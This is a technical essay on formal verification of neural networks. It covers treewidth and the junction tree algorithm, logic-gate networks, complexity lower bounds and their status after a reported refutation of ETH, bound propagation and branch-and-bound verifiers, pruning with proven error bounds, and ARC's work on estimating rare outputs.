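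A tree of image patches spreads the input out better. Suppose a group of four binary neurons reads each 2 by 2 block of pixels in a black-and-white image. Another group of four reads each 2 by 2 block of these groups, and so on, with no overlap between blocks. A bag can hold one group and the four groups it reads, or 20 neurons, so the constraint graph has treewidth at most 19 for an image of any size. For a 16 by 16 image, 21 tables of about a million rows and 64 much smaller ones would cover all 2^256 images. But only four bits could leave each quarter of the image, and any stroke that crossed a boundary between blocks would be hard to recognise. We know of no one who has tested this design for exhaustive analysis.

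Of the designs that researchers have trained and analysed completely, the closest is that of Shi and colleagues. Their digit classifiers have overlapping patches but only one neuron at each position. The classifiers were accurate, but they only had to distinguish two digits, which is much easier than distinguishing all ten.

A third option is block-structured connections. A designer could build the network as a chain of small modules that communicate only through a few chosen neurons, rather than relying on training to produce that structure. Again, we know of no published accuracy figures for a network built this way.

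### Networks of logic gates

In a *logic-gate network*, every neuron is a gate with two binary inputs. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to train one. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input gates. Smooth functions replace the gates so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. For example, multiplication replaces AND. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

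These networks suit the junction tree algorithm in two ways. Each value takes one bit, and a gate with its two inputs forms a clique of only three variables, so there are no large sums inside the network. The difficulty is that the standard design wires each gate's two inputs in a fixed random pattern. A gate then has about four neighbours on average, counting its two inputs and the gates that use its output, which would be more than enough to give an ordinary random graph high treewidth. Arranging the gates in layers changes the details, but there is still no reason to expect small separators when the wiring between long layers is random.

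A very shallow network can be an exception. *LILogic Net* (2025) tests networks with a single layer of about 8,000 gates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One version turns each image into 21,504 bits by comparing every colour value with seven thresholds. If each gate is treated as an edge between the two bits it reads, each bit has about 0.75 neighbours on average. With random wiring, this is below the critical value of 1, so the treewidth is almost certainly at most 2. But the seven bits for one colour value aren't independent, since a value above 0.5 is also above 0.25. An analysis restricted to real images has to keep each group of seven bits together. The resulting 3,072 groups have about five neighbours each, so the treewidth is high.

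Logic-gate networks are also less accurate than the best ordinary networks on harder tasks. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) lists accuracies of 62.22% on CIFAR-10 and 30.96% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Replacing the mixtures with single gates can also lower accuracy, which fell from 90.72% to 87.46% in one of the paper's baseline tests.

Differentiable logic gate networks can do reasonably well with connections that nobody optimised, which leaves some room for choosing the connections to suit the analysis. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites a claim by Petersen and colleagues, who introduced these networks, that fixing random connections before training doesn't harm performance. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) finds that it does, but only slightly. Learning the connections raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.73 percentage points,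 and a network with 512,000 neurons and learned connections did better than a randomly wired one with 1.28 million neurons.

The usual way to learn connections could also keep the treewidth low if each gate chose only among nearby gates. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), each input of a gate has a pool of candidate gates in the previous layer, and training selects one of them. Suppose that the gates in each layer form a row, and that the pools for gate j contain only gates j to j + 3 of the previous row. The network then has a tree decomposition in which each bag contains the variables at four neighbouring positions in every row. With five rows of gates and one of inputs, each bag has 24 variables, so the treewidth is at most 23 however long the rows are.

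Small pools of candidates may be good enough. In one test in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 128 raised accuracy only from 53.24% to 54.94%, though those candidates were not restricted to neighbouring gates.

The final step needs extra bits. These networks usually choose the class with the most output gates equal to 1, so to find out whether one class can ever have a higher count than another, an algorithm has to track the difference between the two counts. If each class has 1,000 output gates, this difference takes 11 bits, which brings the largest table to 2^35 rows, or about 34 billion. A large computer could just about handle a table of this size, but the algorithm would have to repeat the analysis for each pair of classes.

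However, each output gate can then depend on at most 16 neighbouring input bits, so the network can only count small local patterns. If the pixels are in row order, it can't compare a pixel with the one below it unless the image is very narrow. Longer-range connections would help, but each one that passes over a bag may add another variable to it. We know of no experiment that measures how much accuracy a logic-gate network loses as its designer lowers the limit on treewidth.

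## What else can make analysis feasible when treewidth is high?

When a network's treewidth is high, we can still exploit its actual weights, restrict the analysis to a small region of inputs, or accept a proven bound instead of an exact answer. Looking for another helpful property of the graph is much less promising. Several theorems show that low treewidth is the only property of a graph that makes every problem on it easy, although one of the assumptions behind them was found to be false in October 2026.

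### Could another graph property replace treewidth?

A class of graphs has unbounded treewidth if there is no upper limit on the treewidth of its members, as with the class of all grids. In 2007, Martin Grohe proved that if an algorithm can list the members of a class, then constraint satisfaction problems whose constraint graphs belong to that class are solvable in polynomial time exactly when its treewidth is bounded. The proof assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], which means that no algorithm can find k mutually joined vertices in a graph in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the graph, for any computable function f.

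The standard algorithm takes about n^k time, where n is the size of the problem and k is the treewidth. In *Can You Beat Treewidth?*, Marx (2010) asked whether a much faster algorithm, such as one taking n^(log k) time, might exist for some special class of graphs. He proved that if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, the exponent must grow at least about as fast as k/log k on every class of graphs with unbounded treewidth. The proof spreads a 3-SAT formula with m constraints over a graph of treewidth k, so that each vertex stores the values of only about (m log k)/k variables. A faster algorithm for the graph would then solve 3-SAT quickly enough to contradict ETH.

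*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) extended Marx's result to Bayesian networks, the expert systems for which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter designed the junction tree algorithm. The proof adds a true-or-false variable for each constraint and checks that all of these variables are true. It does this by placing one small AND gate at each bag of a tree decomposition and linking the gates along the tree, because a single AND gate with all the variables as inputs would form a huge clique. The linked gates raise the treewidth by at most 3. An analyst could use the same method to check a property with hundreds of separate conditions.

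All three results require the number of possible values per variable to grow. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) gives a version of Marx's theorem for a single fixed graph, in which only the number of values grows. In a neural network, this would mean the number of bits per value, b, grows while the connections stay the same. The theorems therefore don't cover a network whose values always have eight bits.

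*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) closed this gap with a proof for binary variables. It shows that even on the easiest graph of each treewidth k, the running time for the hardest constraints grows faster than any polynomial in k. The proof starts from an NP-complete problem on planar graphs. Every planar graph is a minor of a grid, and every graph of high enough treewidth has a large grid as a minor, so a solver for the high-treewidth graph can also solve the planar problem. The proof needed the treewidth that guarantees a grid minor to be at most polynomial in the grid's side length, which was a conjecture until Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved it. The remaining assumption is that NP is not contained in P/poly, meaning that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution even with a different program for each input length.

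*New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) gives a similar result for quadratic optimisation problems whose variables are binary or range from 0 to 1. Like Soltanalian's theorem about noise, the result assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP efficiently.

### Which of these results still hold?

Researchers refuted several standard hypotheses about running times within a few weeks in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two about problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Later that month, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute ETH. For 3-SAT with n variables, their running time is

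2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

This is only slightly less than exponential. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is still about 0.97n.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to an older and weaker assumption, the satisfiability hypothesis (SH). Under SH, no algorithm solves Boolean formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it. They show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents. Their table of converted bounds does not include Marx's theorem, whose bound has the treewidth in the exponent of the problem size.

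| Result | Values per variable | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grohe | unlimited | FPT ≠ W[1] | weaker than ETH, so not refuted with it |
| Marx | unlimited | ETH | refuted |
| Kwisthout and colleagues | unlimited | ETH | refuted |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | two | NP not in P/poly | stands |
| *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* | two, or any number from 0 to 1 | NP not in BPP | stands |

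Marx's reduction is still correct, but it no longer rules out a faster algorithm, because it shows only that such an algorithm would refute ETH. The basic claim that no other graph property can replace treewidth doesn't depend on ETH.

The refutation also affects the theorem of Froese and colleagues on real-valued networks with d inputs. Their bound on how fast the exponent must grow with d relied on ETH, so it is no longer supported. But their proof also turns the problem of finding d mutually joined nodes into one of verifying a network with d inputs. Verification is therefore still not fixed-parameter tractable in d, or in treewidth, unless FPT = W[1].

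For networks with a fixed number of bits, the question is whether the factor 2^(b(k+1)) could be much smaller. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (November 2026) studies optimisation problems with a fixed set of values and a fixed set of permitted cost functions. For each choice of these sets, it finds a constant c such that an algorithm takes time c^k times a polynomial, and proves that no smaller constant is possible unless a hypothesis called tw-SETH is false. Under tw-SETH, satisfiability for formulas of treewidth k takes about 2^k steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't refute tw-SETH, because their running time depends on the total number of variables, which can be far larger than k.

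The rectangle bound on what low-treewidth networks can compute needs no such hypothesis.

### One network has only one set of weights

These theorems allow any constraints on the graph, and their proofs use this freedom. Chandrasekaran and colleagues merge two vertices by requiring them to have equal values, and delete an edge by giving it a constraint that every setting meets. In a trained network, the weights already determine every constraint, so we can't turn a neuron into an exact copy of its neighbour.

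Some networks with high treewidth are therefore easy to analyse. If none of the 26,432 weights in the small digit classifier were negative, raising a pixel's value could never lower an output, so each output would be largest when every pixel had its highest permitted value. Running the network once on those values would find the exact maximum for any region that gives each pixel its own range, even though the treewidth would still be 42. Other questions can remain hard, such as counting the inputs that push an output past a limit.

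Trained weights are not all positive, but no adversary chose them to make analysis hard. Even so, Soltanalian showed that random noise in the weights doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to analyze. The proof uses networks where the noise is too small to matter. Each network represents a logical formula and has four ReLUs per clause, plus one spare. Its largest output is exactly a third of the maximum number of clauses that can hold at once.

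It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas where all m clauses can hold from formulas where at most nine-tenths can. The network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of about 0.017m on each side. Noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 in every weight and bias shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. An efficient verifier for noisy networks would therefore also distinguish the two kinds of formula.

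Practical verifiers rely instead on the fact that most neurons don't switch between active and inactive within a small region of inputs.

### Fixing most of the ReLUs

Suppose a neuron takes 784 pixels as input with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and its weighted sum for a certain image is 1. If each pixel can change by at most 0.02, the sum can change by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.784, so the neuron is active for every image in that range and we can replace its ReLU with a linear function. If each pixel can change by 0.1, the sum can change by up to 3.92, so the neuron might switch off. Such a neuron is called *unstable*.

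The simplest way to find these ranges is *interval bound propagation*. It takes the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron in one layer and calculates the lowest and highest possible sums in the next. This is fast but ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 4, but the true total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Such errors compound from layer to layer.

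*CROWN* avoids much of it by expressing each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so that terms like x₂ can cancel. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with these two lines and works backwards from the output to the inputs. An improved version, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each neuron to get the tightest result.

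Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, compared several methods on 85 problems from the verification competition. The networks classify handwritten digits and have 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives averages per problem. The last two methods in the table use integer programming, which treats each unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no variable.

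| Method | ReLUs fixed | ReLUs still unstable | Width of a neuron's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 122 | 634 | 2,028 |
| CROWN | 454 | 302 | 96 |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 269 | 54 |
| Integer programming, all earlier layers | 654 | 102 | 12.9 |
| Integer programming, a few layers at a time | 654 | 102 | 12.4 |

Better bounds reduce the number of activation patterns from 2^634 to 2^102. They also shrink the network graph, because a neuron that is always inactive outputs 0 and can be deleted. In the last row, about 622 of the fixed neurons are always inactive, which leaves 134 of the original 756. If a network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 45 remain in each, the upper bound on its treewidth falls from 511 to 89. A bound of 89 is still too high for the junction tree algorithm, but the reduction is much larger than scattered pruning would give, and the answer is still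 exact for the region.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds don't settle the question, a verifier can split it into cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure, known as *branch and bound*:

1. Calculate a bound on the output for the whole region. If it excludes the forbidden output, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.
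3. Calculate new bounds for each subproblem. They are usually tighter, because one more neuron is now linear.
4. Keep splitting the subproblems that remain unsettled. If every one is eventually proved safe, the property holds for the whole region.

If a subproblem still isn't safe after all its ReLUs are fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can find a bad input. With 102 unstable ReLUs, the procedure could create up to 2^102 final cases, but it often stops far earlier. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for the leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, on five image classifiers. The running time therefore depends mainly on how many ReLUs need splitting before the bounds suffice, not on the treewidth.

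Recent work tries to reduce the number of subproblems further. Ren and colleagues noticed that bounds nearly always improve along each branch. Their method splits several ReLUs at once, then searches backwards for the point where the branch first becomes safe. On 500 problems, this reduced average time by 17% to 30%. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) uses results from one branch to rule out cases in others. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that makes neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. It can then exclude this combination from all other branches by adding the constraint z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, where z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If neuron 1 turns out to be irrelevant to the proof, the constraint becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which excludes more cases.

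α-β-CROWN won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, and the 2024 version included Zhou and colleagues' method. The competition's benchmarks range from the digit classifiers in the table to VGG-16, with its 138 million weights. Zhou and colleagues report that their method solves more problems than other leading tools on benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which require much larger networks than handwritten digits do.

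Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be analyzed. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes to store, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to calculate its bounds. Splitting the work between two processors halved this, but in deeper networks their method had to use interval bounds for some intermediate layers. Splitting changed the final bounds by less than a millionth for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, by 2 to 6 with four layers, and by about 800 with six. A second method, which splits only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged and produced a complete proof for a large CIFAR-100 network.

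These methods work best on small input regions. If every pixel can take any value, few neurons are fixed, the bounds are very loose, and the number of cases can become enormous. A proof about images close to one photograph doesn't apply to a different photograph, so a verifier would have to cover the whole input space with separate regions to prove something about all images.

### Passing less information between layers

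Bound propagation resembles the junction tree algorithm with much smaller messages. An exact message between two layers of w neurons, with b bits per neuron, may need 2^(bw) rows, whereas interval bounds need only 2w numbers. Bound propagation stays fast at any treewidth, but it doesn't record which combinations of values can occur together.

Zhao and colleagues' last method solves an exact problem over a short window of layers. To find the range of a neuron in layer 4, for instance, it may include only layers 3 and 4, starting from the ranges already found for layer 2. The window then moves forward by one layer. Within each window, the method accounts for every relationship between neurons, but it passes only each neuron's separate range to the next window. A longer window should give tighter bounds if the solver has unlimited time. In practice, the short windows did slightly better than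 the full problem, probably because each calculation was limited to 30 seconds and the solver got further on the smaller ones.

A tree decomposition can also speed up approximate methods directly. *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) uses semidefinite programming, which adds a variable for the product of each pair of neuron values, arranges these products in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Every genuine set of products meets this condition, so the method never proves a false property. It can fail to prove a true one, because some impossible combinations also meet the condition.

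For a network with ten layers of 50 neurons, the full matrix has 501 rows, including one for the constant 1. But each constraint involves only two adjacent layers, so the network's graph has a *chordal* extension, meaning we can add edges without linking non-adjacent layers until every cycle of four or more vertices has a shortcut. The largest cliques of this extension are the bags of a tree decomposition. A theorem about chordal graphs lets us replace the large semidefinite condition with nine smaller ones, each on a matrix of 101 rows. If the work for a matrix grows with the cube of its size, the replacement reduces the total work by a factor of about 14, and this factor increases with depth.

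The computation this method needs grows polynomially with the size of the bags, whereas the junction tree algorithm's grows exponentially. Bags of 100 real-valued variables are therefore manageable. Including products of more variables can tighten the bounds, but the matrices grow quickly. For a bag of 100 variables, the matrix has 101 rows at the lowest level, 5,151 at the next and 176,851 at the one after that.

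Splitting the matrix loses no accuracy at the lowest level, but it restricts which extra constraints we can use. Some earlier methods tighten the result by comparing the slopes of every pair of activation functions, which takes 124,750 constraints for 500 neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these out because they would link distant layers and break the chain of small bags. Even so, they report better accuracy and shorter running times than other methods on networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations.

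### Deleting weights and bounding the error

Another option is to simplify the network until its treewidth is low, analyse the simplified version exactly, and prove that the original can't differ from it by much. The proof is needed because circuits extracted by pruning can behave differently from the full network on untested inputs. The simplified network must also use few bits per value, since verification is NP-complete for real-valued networks only four neurons wide.

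The limit is easy to calculate layer by layer. Let L be the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of the original layer, and let δ be the largest sum of absolute weights that we delete from any neuron. Let M be the largest value that enters the layer in the simplified network, which the exact analysis can tell us. If the values entering the layer differ by at most e between the two networks, the values leaving it differ by at most

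L × e + δ × M.

The first term is the earlier error passed through the original weights, and the second is the new error from deleting weights. A ReLU can't increase the difference.

As an example, take two inputs between 0 and 1, followed by two layers of two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.1x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 2x₂)
- g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + 0.1h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(0.1h₁ + 2h₂)

Deleting the four weights of 0.1 leaves two separate chains. In the first layer, L is 2.1, δ is 0.1 and M is 1, so the error is at most 0.1. The simplified values of h₁ and h₂ are at most 2, so the error after the second layer is at most 2.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.41. The simplified network's outputs never exceed 4, so the original's never exceed 4.41. This limit is exact, because the original reaches 4.41 when both inputs are 1.

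With D layers of the same kind, the error is at most 2.1^D − 2^D. The next table compares this bound with that of a network whose weights are 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 2 and 0.1, so that L is 1.

| Layers | Largest simplified value, weights 2 and 0.1 | Error bound | Largest simplified value, weights 0.95 and 0.05 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
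| 5 | 32 | 8.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 644 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.7 million | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In both networks, we delete about 5% of the weight into each neuron, and after 20 layers the error bound is larger than the value itself. When L is 1, the error grows by at most δ × M per layer.

Lowering the treewidth of a real network would mean deleting much more than 5%. If a neuron's weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, the smallest 50% of them make up about 20% of the total absolute weight, the smallest 90% make up 74%, and the smallest 99% make up 96%. Expander-like layers can keep about 80% of their treewidth even at 99% sparsity, so this method would usually delete nearly all of the weight and still leave the treewidth too high. Retraining the remaining weights improves average performance, but it also changes those weights by amounts that must be added to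 δ. Deploying the pruned network itself would be simpler, because it would not need to be compared with the original.

The method is more promising in small regions, where we can replace a deleted connection with its average contribution over the region instead of with 0. In the two-layer example, if both inputs lie between 0.49 and 0.51, we replace 0.1x₂ with 0.05, which is wrong by at most 0.001. Doing the same in the second layer gives a final error of at most 2.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0041, a hundredth of the earlier bound. We could also use a verifier to bound the difference between the original and simplified networks directly, as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits. This accounts for errors that cancel, but the verifier then has to handle the original network as well.

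### Compact proofs and estimates

Understanding how a network works may give a shorter proof than checking every case. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each giving a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over all inputs. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Shorter proofs used an explanation of the model, such as attention focusing on the largest number, and bounded the effect of everything the explanation left out.

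More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the same as with deleted weights. Each part of the model deviates slightly and irregularly from the explanation, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these deviations. For a larger model, that allowance could exceed the effect to be proved.

One way around this is to give up the guarantee and estimate how often something happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to make such estimates more accurately than random testing can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Finding the failure by testing would take about 10^18 samples. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply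 the results.

ARC's general goal is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output, given the network and an explanation of its structure. In the time it takes to run the network on N random inputs, the algorithm should produce an estimate with an error no larger than that of averaging the N outputs. The explanation may be as long as the network and need not be understandable to a person. The algorithm must also reason from the structure instead of extrapolating from samples. For example, if a network with n binary inputs is known to output 1 on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and there is no other reason to expect a 1, the algorithm should estimate the average as only 100/2^n.

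One method of this kind treats the values in each layer as multivariate normal and passes only their means and covariances to the next layer. For 256 neurons, that is 33,152 numbers, while an exact table of binary values would have 2^256 rows. ARC also reports an algorithm that matches sampling when estimating the size of an intersection of random half-spaces. A layer of threshold neurons feeding a single AND gate computes such an intersection, and its graph can be fully connected, so this approach doesn't need low treewidth. But an estimate of one in 10^18 doesn't prove that no bad input exists, and the estimate can be far too low if the three conditions are less independent than assumed in the explanation.
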